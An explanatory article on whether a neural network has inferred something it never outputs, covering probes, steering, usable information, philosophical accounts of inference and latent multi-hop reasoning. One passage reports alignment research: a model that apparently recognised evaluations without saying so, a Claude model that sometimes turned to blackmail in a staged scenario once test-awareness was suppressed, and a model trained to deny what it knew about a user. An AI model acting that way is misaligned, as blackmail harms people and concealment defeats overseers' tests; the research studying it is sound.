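# When a neural network counts as having inferred something it never outputs

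## What the question asks, and the parts of a network it concerns

A neural network, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of numerical steps, which its developers tune by training it on examples. Between reading a message and producing a reply, a language model computes millions of intermediate numbers that no user sees. Researchers have found patterns in those numbers that track facts about the user, such as gender or political leaning, that the user did not state and the reply does not mention. There is no agreement on whether such a pattern counts as a conclusion the network has drawn, or as something it believes or knows. Engineers, philosophers and lawyers apply different tests, which can give different results for the same system.

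### The ballet case

A user tells a chatbot that she does ballet and asks for career advice. The model suggests nursing. She never mentions her gender, and neither does the reply. Did the model infer that she is a woman?

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, ran the experiment behind this example. They put a user's sport into the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation starts, as though the chatbot had remembered it from an earlier chat. They then asked the model to choose between a stereotypically male occupation and a stereotypically female one, and the sport shifted the choice along stereotyped lines. Their 2026 paper, *Are AI Systems Incompatible with Data Privacy?*, gives the ballet version, in which the model is more likely to point a ballet dancer than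 a wrestler towards nursing rather than medicine.

At least three different processes inside the model would produce the same reply. The model may have computed a state that represents "this user is a woman", and that state may have made it more likely to answer with nursing. It may have computed such a state but not used it, because ballet and nursing are already associated in its training text. Or it may have computed nothing about gender.

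A model could plausibly arrive at its answer without using the user's gender. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) found that the topic of a conversation predicted a model's advice much better than the user's demographics did. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reports that answers shifted with wording typical of women or of men, while a male or female name at the end of the message made no significant difference. These findings do not settle the ballet case, though. The first study used real conversations, where clues to gender are usually faint, whereas ballet is among the strongest stereotypical clues.

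The model's inference also doesn't have to be correct. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes who the user is from who the model takes the user to be, and the question here concerns only the second. If the dancer were a man, the model could still have inferred that he was a woman. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) found similar errors, in which stereotyped cues led models to assume a gender other than the one the user had stated.

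### Inside the network

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic with fixed settings. The numbers a layer computes for a particular input are its activations. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, has 24 layers and represents each token with 2,880 numbers.

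In a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, every token has a vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads that vector, *h*, computes *f*(*h*) from it and adds the result back in, so the vector coming out is *h* + *f*(*h*). *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes the stream as a shared memory for all the layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine what it writes next.

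A fifty-token message therefore leaves roughly three and a half million numbers in the residual stream of GPT-OSS, and the user sees none of them. In that sense, almost nothing in a network appears in its output. The question is only interesting for patterns that might represent something. These are hard to spot because raw lists of numbers are opaque to a human reader, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

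Much research starts from the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, the space of all the vectors a layer could produce. A direction is a fixed set of proportions among the numbers in a vector, and an activation that lies further along it carries more of the concept, whatever else it encodes. In a toy network with only three numbers per token, the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) might run from "man" towards "woman". Multiplying it entry by entry with the activation (2, −1, 4) and adding the results gives 1.2 + 0 + 3.2 = 4.4, which places the activation well on the "woman" side. Chen, Wu and colleagues report directions of this kind in several chatbots for the user's gender, age, education and socioeconomic status in *What Kind of User Are You?*

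A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of those activations. To build theirs, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti wrote 2,500 messages in which invented users stated their gender, race and wealth. They added remarks about other people ("my neighbor is rich") so that the probe would learn to distinguish the user's traits from other people's. They then ran it on messages that mentioned only a name, a job or a sport. The probe is separate from the model, and its predictions don't affect the reply.

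An intervention, by contrast, changes the activations while the model is running to see how the output changes. One kind, steering, adds a multiple of a direction to the activations. Subtracting ten times the direction in the toy network turns (2, −1, 4) into (−4, −1, −4), which scores −5.6, on the "man" side. If the chatbot then recommended medicine to the ballet dancer, that would be evidence that gender contributed to the nursing advice. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti steered along their gender direction, which changed the model's guess about whether the user was called Luna or Max. They did not test whether steering changed the career advice, so their experiment does not show which of the three histories produced that advice.

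### Two senses of "inference"

Engineers use "inference" to mean running a trained model, as opposed to training it. Every chatbot reply is a product of inference in this sense. In the older sense, to infer is to draw a conclusion, for example that someone who does ballet is probably a woman. The question here concerns only the older sense, and "internal inference" will mean a conclusion that a network draws from its input and carries in its activations.

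Official texts mix these senses of "infer". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which explain what counts as an AI system under the EU's AI Act, equate the capability to infer with "the process of obtaining the outputs". They extend it to deriving models or algorithms from data, which mostly happens during development. The same paragraph cites an international standard that defines inference as reasoning from known premises to conclusions, and the Commission sees no contradiction between the two. The definitions may be compatible, but a particular case can easily meet one without the other, since the chatbot obtains the output "nursing" whether or not it derived anything about gender on the way. Establishing that a system "infers" within the meaning of the Act therefore doesn't establish what it inferred about the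 dancer.

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to draw a conclusion. Paul Boghossian holds that a thinker who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of that. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, thinks this requirement is too strict. For example, someone can go to bed wondering how a friend will react to a forecast of rain and wake up knowing that the friend will cancel the bike ride, having drawn the conclusion without conscious thought. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, hold that inference is at its core a transition between mental representations, guided by rules built into a system's architecture.

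On Boghossian's view, a network that went from "ballet" to "woman" would count as inferring only if it also treated the first as a reason for the second. The two more permissive accounts drop or soften that demand, but both still require the states involved to be genuine representations of the right kind. If these accounts are right, the fact that a network never outputs a conclusion is only weak evidence that it didn't infer it. People often draw conclusions without putting them into words, even to themselves.

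### Three readings of "never outputs"

The phrase "never outputs" is ambiguous too, and the readings pick out different systems.

On the weakest reading, the conclusion is unspoken if the model does not state it by default. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a simple example. Researchers gave the company's model Claude the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered 8. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, yet a pattern linked to it was active partway through the processing. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer became 6. The conclusion in the ballet case, as described above, is also unspoken in this sense. Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply, and a conclusion that appears there no longer counts as unspoken. But Zhong, Raghunathan and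 colleagues found in *User awareness in frontier models* that models changed their behaviour according to who the user seemed to be and rarely mentioned this in their reasoning.

On a stronger reading, the conclusion must be unsayable, meaning that nothing could get the model to state it. This is hard to establish, because the model's denial doesn't prove it and a single prompt that draws out the conclusion refutes it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give advice suited to a woman while denying, when asked, that it knew the user's gender. The denials held up against direct questions. They were much weaker when the researchers wrote the opening words of the model's answer, something like "My secret is:", and let the model continue, so the conclusion was sayable.

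The clearest example of a conclusion that a network cannot state comes from a system without language. The social media platform X uses a recommender to suggest accounts to follow. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) describe a direction inside it that reproduces users' positions on a left–right scale. The recommender outputs accounts, so no input will make it output the sentence "this user is conservative". The direction still affects what users see. When the researchers removed it, the suggestions became more politically diverse.

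On the strongest reading, the conclusion is inert, meaning it has no effect on any output. Anthropic compares this to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. In the ballet case, a probe would detect "woman" in the activations, but erasing the information it detects would not change any reply. Researchers can test only some inputs, so it is much easier to show that a state has an effect than that it has none. For example, a gender state might make no difference to the career advice but still affect which first name the model guesses.

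Anything inert is also unsayable, since a statement is an output, and anything unsayable is unspoken. The reverse isn't true, as the spider and the recommender show. But a chatbot whose gender state was inert might still answer "a woman" when asked, by working it out again from the word "ballet". The readings therefore have to apply to a particular internal state, not to the fact it represents. Another of Anthropic's experiments illustrates this. Researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the patterns that Claude draws on for its reports. Claude then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in it, answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, however, it kept writing fluent Spanish. Claude can say that a text is in Spanish, but the state that kept it writing Spanish was evidently not the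 one it reports from.

### Who needs an answer

Interpretability researchers, who study the internals of networks, need a criterion for inference to describe their own findings. "The model infers the user's gender" is a stronger claim than "a probe can predict the user's gender from the activations", and a reader will expect different behaviour from a model that fits the first description. Holmov and colleagues make the same distinction between information that is merely present in activations and a state whose causal role researchers can test.

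Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, want to learn what a model knows, including what it doesn't say. How they describe that knowledge matters in practice. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which, as they put it, the model believed but did not say that it was being evaluated. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, it may not behave well outside the test. An Anthropic experiment gives some reason to worry about this, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in a staged scenario designed to tempt it, but sometimes did once researchers had switched off the patterns associated with suspecting a fiction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede, however, that they have no ground truth against which to check "believed", because a model's underlying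 beliefs can't be observed.

Courts and regulators have to decide whether a company processed data about a person. EU law gives special protection to data revealing political opinions, among other things. As far as outsiders know, X's engineers never told the recommender to work out anyone's politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that if the law doesn't cover internal states that reveal such opinions, companies can exploit them and truthfully say they never set out to profile anybody, but if it does, a large family of AI systems is unlawful as built.

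### The candidate tests

Researchers and lawyers have several tests to choose from, and they combine them differently. Applied to the ballet case, they are:

- Decodability: a probe can recover "woman" from the activations.
- Causal use: later computation in the network depends on the state that carries "woman".
- Counterfactual intervention: changing "woman" to "man" from outside changes the advice accordingly.
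- Report: the model can state the conclusion when someone asks, or under some less direct form of questioning.
- Belief and knowledge: the state guides the model's answers across many tasks, as a belief would, and meets whatever further conditions knowledge requires.
- Legal attribution: the law treats the state as data about the dancer, or as something that the system or its operator knew.

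## Inferring something versus merely containing the information

A user's message that mentions ballet contains information about the user's gender before any network processes it. If containing that information were enough for inference, the message itself would count as having inferred that the user is a woman. A useful test therefore has to identify something the network does with the message.

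### Why processing never adds information

Information theory measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. The mutual information I(Y; X) is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, for an observer who has unlimited computing power and knows how X and Y go together. Let Y be the user's gender, X the message and h(X) the activations at some layer. Since the network computes h(X) from X,

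I(Y; h(X)) ≤ I(Y; X).

By the data processing inequality, a layer can preserve or lose what the message reveals about gender, but it can't add to it. The network's weights store a lot about ballet dancers, but that makes no difference here because the observer in the definition already knows all of it. So if inferring a fact meant gaining information about it, no network would infer anything. But if it only meant having the information, a network would infer every fact that its activations determine, including facts it has no way of working out.

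Mutual information is far from the ordinary idea of knowing something. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* that an encrypted message has the same mutual information with an opponent's plans as the plain text does, since unlimited computation would break the code. But a reader who can't break the code learns nothing about the plans from the message.

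### Usable information

Xu and colleagues' repair is to limit the observer. They fix a family V of permitted decoders, for example all logistic ones, which turn a weighted sum of their inputs into a probability. A decoder pays a penalty of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the true answer. The penalty is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a correct answer given with certainty. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average penalty that any decoder in V can reach when it sees X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without X. The usable information is the difference:

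I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, the data processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information, for example by decrypting a message.

A network with only two hidden units can show the effect. It computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Its hidden units are h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and its output is y = h1 − 2·h2.

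| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the four inputs are equally likely. A decoder that doesn't see the input can do no better than predict 50% every time, so H_V(Y) is 1 bit. A logistic decoder that sees the input computes a score w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b, which should be high for (0, 1) and (1, 0) and low for (0, 0) and (1, 1). But the scores in each pair add up to the same total, w1 + w2 + 2b, so any weights that reduce the prediction loss on one pair increase it by at least as much on the other. The decoder therefore still does best by predicting 50% every time. H_V(Y|X) is also 1 bit, and the usable information is 0.

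At the hidden layer, the score c·(h1 − 2·h2 − ½) is positive whenever y is 1 and negative whenever y is 0. As c grows, the penalty shrinks towards zero, so the usable information is 1 bit. The mutual information with y is 1 bit at both the input and the hidden layer. The network has made y readable while discarding half a bit of information about the input. The hidden layer holds 1.5 bits about the input instead of 2 because it no longer distinguishes (0, 1) from (1, 0).

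One objection is that the verdict depends on V. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes usable information as "observer-relative", and the example shows this. If V includes small neural networks, the input already has 1 bit of usable information and the hidden layer adds nothing. If V contains only logistic decoders that see h1 alone, the hidden layer has 0 bits too. Xu and colleagues regard the explicit choice of V as "a feature instead of a bug". That is a fair reply if the aim is to measure what a particular observer can learn. It helps less with whether this network inferred something, which shouldn't depend on which decoders a researcher chooses.

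A better reply is to base the choice of decoder on how the network itself uses its representations. Each layer of a transformer begins by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, and so does the final step that scores the next token. A linear decoder, which is limited to weighted sums, is therefore a reasonable approximation of what one later step could pick up, though several layers together can extract more. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can carry a lot of information about a fact in a highly non-linear form and still score low with linear decoders.

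The ballet case shows a different weakness. A logistic decoder given only which words a message contains could predict the user's gender well by putting a large weight on "ballet". Most of the usable information is therefore already in the input, and the network may add very little. But the decoder predicts well only because researchers fitted it to users whose gender they knew, and it learned from that data that most people who mention ballet are women. A language model has to supply that knowledge from its own weights. The lack of a rise in usable information is therefore poor evidence that a network hasn't inferred something, though a rise is still good evidence that it has.

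### Copying, looking up and deriving

A rise in usable information also does not show how the network reached its conclusion. If a user writes "I am a woman", a network that represents her as a woman has only copied a stated fact. If she mentions ballet, the network may be looking up a stored association between two words. Suppose she writes "My parents never had a son". No word in that sentence is typical of women, and "son" suggests a man. To conclude that she is a woman, the network has to combine what the sentence says about her parents' children with the fact that she is one of them.

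Researchers mostly study this difference with two-hop questions, which require a model to find an intermediate fact and use it to find the answer. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of naming the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could find the year and then the host, but it could also answer "United States" because that name so often appears near hers. Yang and colleagues therefore exclude questions where the starting name and the answer might have appeared together in training. Even with this precaution, according to *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), it remains unclear whether models take the two steps separately or store the combined relation as a single fact. A more direct test is to change the intermediate fact inside the network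 and see whether the answer changes to match. For example, when a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers can replace Texas with California.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, ruled out the shortcuts by controlling all the training data. They invented two separate worlds of 500 entities each, with a shared set of 50 relations, and trained small transformers on every single-step fact about both. All the two-step training examples came from the first world. A model that had memorised answers, or had learned a second step that worked only for intermediate entities in those examples, could answer new two-step questions about the first world but none about the second. Answering those would require a general method of composing facts.

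An ordinary eight-layer transformer and two "looped" transformers, which run their input through the same layers twice, each correctly answered at most 1.2% of the questions about the second world. Zhang and Chen then built looped models that feed the intermediate entity into the second pass in the same form as an input word. Two of their three variants became almost perfect when trained only on the answers. But real language models are trained to predict every word, and with that training the best variant's accuracy rose to 78% on average and then declined. These models have only a few million parameters, so their failures are weak evidence about what a large chatbot can do, but they do show that a network can contain both facts without having learned to combine them.

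### What philosophers require

Philosophers disagree about whether looking up an association could ever count as inferring. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) starts from the example of a man who wakes up, recalls that it rained last night and, knowing that rain makes the streets wet, concludes that the streets are wet. Boghossian limits his account to reasoning like this, which is conscious and voluntary even when it is quick. He also requires that the thinker take the premises to support the conclusion, which he calls the "taking" condition. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), he still defends this "agential" conception against its critics.

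A single forward pass, meaning one run of the input through all the layers, could conceivably meet part of the taking condition. To show that it does, researchers would have to find a state that represents "doing ballet is evidence of being a woman", in addition to states for "ballet" and "woman", and show that it helped produce the conclusion. Boghossian's other requirements are much harder to meet. He requires inference to be voluntary, and nobody has a good reason to call a forward pass voluntary. He also requires that the reasoner be able to become aware of why he moves from one belief to another. On his account, this kind of unspoken conclusion is almost certainly not an inference.

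Siegel, in *Inference without Reckoning*, rejects the awareness requirement. In one of her examples, it occurs to a customer waiting in a post office that the clerk is kind. The customer is responding to the clerk's tone of voice, her expressions and the way she handles packages, but couldn't say so. Siegel counts this as inference because the conclusion's rational standing depends on the evidence, so poor evidence makes the conclusion ill-founded. Her account would allow for a badly drawn inference about a ballet dancer. It also assumes that the states involved are open to rational criticism. Siegel excludes early visual processing because its states have no power to justify beliefs, and a sceptic could say the same of a network's activations. On her account, the dispute is then about whether networks have anything like beliefs.

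Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum don't require consciousness either, but they set three conditions for a transition from one state to another to count as an inference. Both states must have parts that combine as the words of a sentence do. A rule built into the system must lead from one state to the other because of how those parts are arranged, whatever they are about. And no outside factor may have caused the transition. A system that goes from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" by a built-in routine specific to rain fails the second condition. To infer that the streets are wet, it would also need to represent "if it is raining, the streets are wet" and apply a general rule for "if" statements.

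By this standard, a direct step from "ballet" to "woman" isn't an inference. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also offer a practical test. Someone who infers that a fruit is yellow from the fact that it's a banana will stop once they learn that bananas are really red. An association doesn't respond to reasons and fades only when the two things it links repeatedly occur apart. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, some models assumed a gender other than the one a user had stated, which is more like association. Siegel could still call this a bad inference.

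General composition of the kind Zhang and Chen looked for is a much better candidate. A network that has it performs the same two steps on any entity because of the entity's position in the question. We don't yet know whether the vectors involved have sentence-like parts. Still, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account is the most useful of these to researchers, because it predicts what happens when they change a problem's content but keep its structure.

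### Keeping track of a hidden state

Some of the best evidence that networks derive conclusions comes from problems in which no single token gives the answer. Researchers generate text with a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random among hidden states and emits a token at each step. A reader who sees only the tokens can at best keep a probability for each hidden state and update it by Bayes' rule as each token arrives. Researchers call these probabilities a "belief state", a technical term that doesn't imply the reader believes anything.

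For example, suppose a process has two states. State A emits the letter F 80% of the time and Q otherwise, state B does the reverse, and after each letter there is a 10% chance of a switch. A reader who initially thinks both states are equally likely and then sees an F should put the probability of A at 0.8. Allowing for a possible switch lowers this to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A second F raises it to 0.592 / 0.644, or about 0.92. That number appears nowhere in the text, and the reader can get it only by combining both letters with knowledge of how the process works.

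Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, trained small transformers on text of this sort. For one process, theory predicts that the possible belief states form a fractal. A linear projection of the residual stream closely reproduced that fractal, although the researchers had trained the network only to predict the next token.

Those networks had been trained on nothing else. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing language models on long strings of letters from 40 hidden processes, 30 of them designed for the study. Linear probes recovered the correct belief states from the models' activations with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the activations, the fit collapsed. They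 also inserted belief states into the part of the activations that the probe had identified. The models predicted about as well as before when the inserted state was correct, and much worse when it was unrelated.

The models' actual predictions were less impressive. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the six, typically predicted about as well as an observer who remembers only the last three to five letters. A model could do that with a rule of thumb about recent letters and no belief state. But Balcells and colleagues found that for most combinations of process and model, the activations supported better predictions than the model made. If they are right, these networks work out more about the hidden process than their output reflects.

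A belief state that probes can recover is also not necessarily the one the network uses. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that probes recovered the belief state from the earliest layers, but transplanting the whole residual stream at those layers did not change the prediction as expected, possibly because later layers gather the evidence again from earlier tokens. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes a case closer to the ballet example, in which models were fine-tuned to recommend flights. Probes then recovered the estimate of the user's preferences that an ideal assistant would hold, but they could not establish whether the recommendations depended on it.

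In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) hid a variable in readable English rather than in strings of random letters. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it, at every token, along one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction changed about every 20 tokens and could only move to a neighbour on a ring. He then trained a smaller model on the documents alone, with no labels for the directions. A linear probe on this model identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process.

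Jerpelea trained one comparison model on text in which the variable could jump to any of the other seven directions. On the ring documents, its probe still reached about 52%, with an R² of 0.41 compared with the main model's 0.49. Most of the main model's success therefore comes from recognising the traces that each direction leaves in the recent text, and only the small remainder comes from knowledge of the ring. The two models performed the same in passages before the first change of direction, where that knowledge is useless. This is the expected result if the main model was combining evidence with what it had learned about the process. The effect is real but modest, and much weaker than in the letter experiments.

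### How many facts models can chain

Chaining facts is a harder test of derivation, because a model that must answer immediately has to complete the whole chain within its layers. Until recently, most models were poor at this. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni et al., 2024) trained models including GPT-4o on invented facts and found that they couldn't combine two of them without writing out the steps, though they could combine one invented fact with one they already knew.

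Newer models do better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The questions were chosen so that guessing the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions correctly when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, and 46% and 18% when it didn't. These numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the model more tokens over which to compute. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions.

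Models answer multi-hop questions much more reliably when the facts are in the prompt than when they must recall them from memory. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested open models with written reasoning switched off. When the prompt listed the necessary facts, mixed with decoys and using invented names, the three main models answered at least 94% of questions with up to three hops. When the models had to recall the facts from memory, they answered 37–64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of those with four hops or more, even though the researchers had checked that they could recall each fact separately.

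Training doesn't easily produce this ability. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, correctly answered about half of a set of very simple two-hop questions, where guessing would get a third right. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) found that the training data a small model needs grows exponentially with the number of hops, while the number of layers it needs grows linearly.

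OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is clearly better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at chaining facts from memory. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani wrote 24 prompts and told the model to answer immediately. He puts its limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. Four of his questions start from a capital city whose airport is named after an inventor, and each identifies the city differently. The model has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and give the element with that atomic number.

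| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 20% | 0% |

The set of questions is small and informal, with 20 to 50 attempts at each, but the difference between the models is too large to be chance. Astra's design may explain part of the difference. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes it as a looped transformer, although OpenAI's chief scientist says the company limited how far it uses looping. An ordinary transformer that works out "Belgrade" in a late layer may already be past the layers that store facts about Belgrade. A looped transformer runs through those layers again.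 In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026), the longest chain a looped model could solve grew with every pass, reaching 25 hops on the tenth. Subramani suspects that looping helped Astra, whereas OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model.

Subramani wrote many of the questions himself, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised their answers. He acknowledges that it may answer some without taking every step, though he thinks this is unlikely for most. Accuracy alone can't show whether Astra took every step. Someone with access to its activations would have to check whether "Belgrade" appears in them before the answer does, and whether the answer depends on it.

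## Linear decodability: what a probe can and cannot show

Researchers usually look for an unspoken conclusion, such as "Belgrade" or "woman", by training a probe on the model's activations. A property is linearly decodable from a layer if a probe that only takes a weighted sum of that layer's activations can predict the property on inputs outside its training data. Many claims that a model "represents" something about its user rest on this test, but a probe can pass it for the wrong reasons.

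For a yes-or-no property such as "the user is a woman", the probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b).

Here h is the activation vector, w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. In the toy network with three numbers per token, the weights (0.6, 0, 0.8) gave the activation (2, −1, 4) a score of 4.4. If b is −1, the total is 3.4, and the probe's estimate of the probability that the user is a woman is σ(3.4), or about 97%.

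To train the probe, researchers run the model on messages from users whose gender they know, record the activations at one layer, and adjust w and b to fit the probe's predictions to the known genders. They then score the probe on held-out messages, often by accuracy or AUC. AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen woman above a randomly chosen man. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

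### Why researchers use linear probes

The best argument for this test is that the network's layers also read the residual stream through weighted sums. If a probe can find weights that pick out "woman", a single unit in the next layer could have those weights too. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti justify their linear probes this way. They also tried a more flexible probe on their smallest model and found no significant improvement.

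The argument shows that the information is available to later layers, but not that any of them uses it. Training sets each layer's weights, and these need not line up with the probe's. A stream of 2,880 numbers can have many directions that later layers don't use.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe is a trained classifier, so it may work out the property itself from the information about the input that the activations preserve. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, with probes that assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech for all its occurrences, so "ballet" might always count as a preposition. ELMo never learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising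 each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task and define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the true labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | True labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, with restricted weights | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
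| One hidden layer, narrowed | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes do about equally well on the true labels. But the probe with a full-width hidden layer memorises random labels almost as well as it learns real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", this probe also often labelled "Systems" as a plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe itself drew this conclusion by detecting signs of a plural and signs of a proper noun separately and then combining them, which a linear probe is less able to do.

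Some researchers now build this control into the definition. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measure linear decodability as selectivity instead of raw accuracy. Selectivity corrects for memorising, but a probe that detects a feminine writing style instead of gender would be selective too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

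Low selectivity can also mislead. The probing method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.5% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective of the methods compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that representations can't help with random labels. A representation that identifies each word clearly plausibly makes the word's label easier to memorise.

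A control also has to match the shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers transplant them. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only how early a state comes. To rule this out, the researchers trained comparison probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes' AUC was higher by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other. In the ballet case, the matching control would give each sport a random gender.

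Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a model's activations for 1,000 users, but only Alice knows the users' genders, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. Sending them plainly takes 1,000 bits. Instead, she can send ten plainly, and both can train the same probe on those ten. She then uses the probe's predictions to encode the next batch, and they retrain as the data grow. Each label takes −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the probe gave the correct answer, as in the definition of usable information. If ten examples are enough for the probe to put 95% on the correct answer each time, every later label takes 0.07 bits and the whole message about 83. If the probe has to memorise users one by one, each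 new label still takes about one bit, so the message stays at about 1,000 bits.

On ELMo's first layer, the true part-of-speech labels took 96 kilobits to send in this way and the random labels took 515, although the probe's accuracy was 97.5% on the true labels and 91.9% on the random ones. At the layer below, which holds only the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the true ones (93.7%), but the random labels still took 302 kilobits and the true ones 173.

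### Networks that have learned almost nothing

A probe can also score well on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang replaced the layers above ELMo's word vectors with an untrained layer, and a linear probe for part of speech reached 96.3% accuracy on it, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% on the two trained layers. The untrained layer's random weights change the word vectors but preserve information about which word each one represents, and that is most of what is needed to predict a word's part of speech.

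The stricter measures better separate trained from untrained networks. Selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained layer, compared with 26.0 and 31.4 for the trained ones. In a similar comparison by Voita and Titov, accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7% without training, but the description length rose from 192 to 294 kilobits.

Both comparison networks kept ELMo's trained word vectors, so neither was wholly untrained. This matters for the ballet case because word vectors alone are known to carry gender stereotypes. If a gender probe did as well on the word vectors as on a middle layer, it might be detecting a fact about the word "ballet" rather than a conclusion the network has drawn about the user.

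### What the text already gives away

A probe for gender can detect anything that correlates with gender in its training data. *It's How You Ask* tested probes on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta. The probes distinguished wording typical of women from wording typical of men with 98.8% accuracy, but identified the gender of the name at the end of a message with at most 71.7% accuracy. A probe trained on real messages from women and men could therefore score well by detecting writing style.

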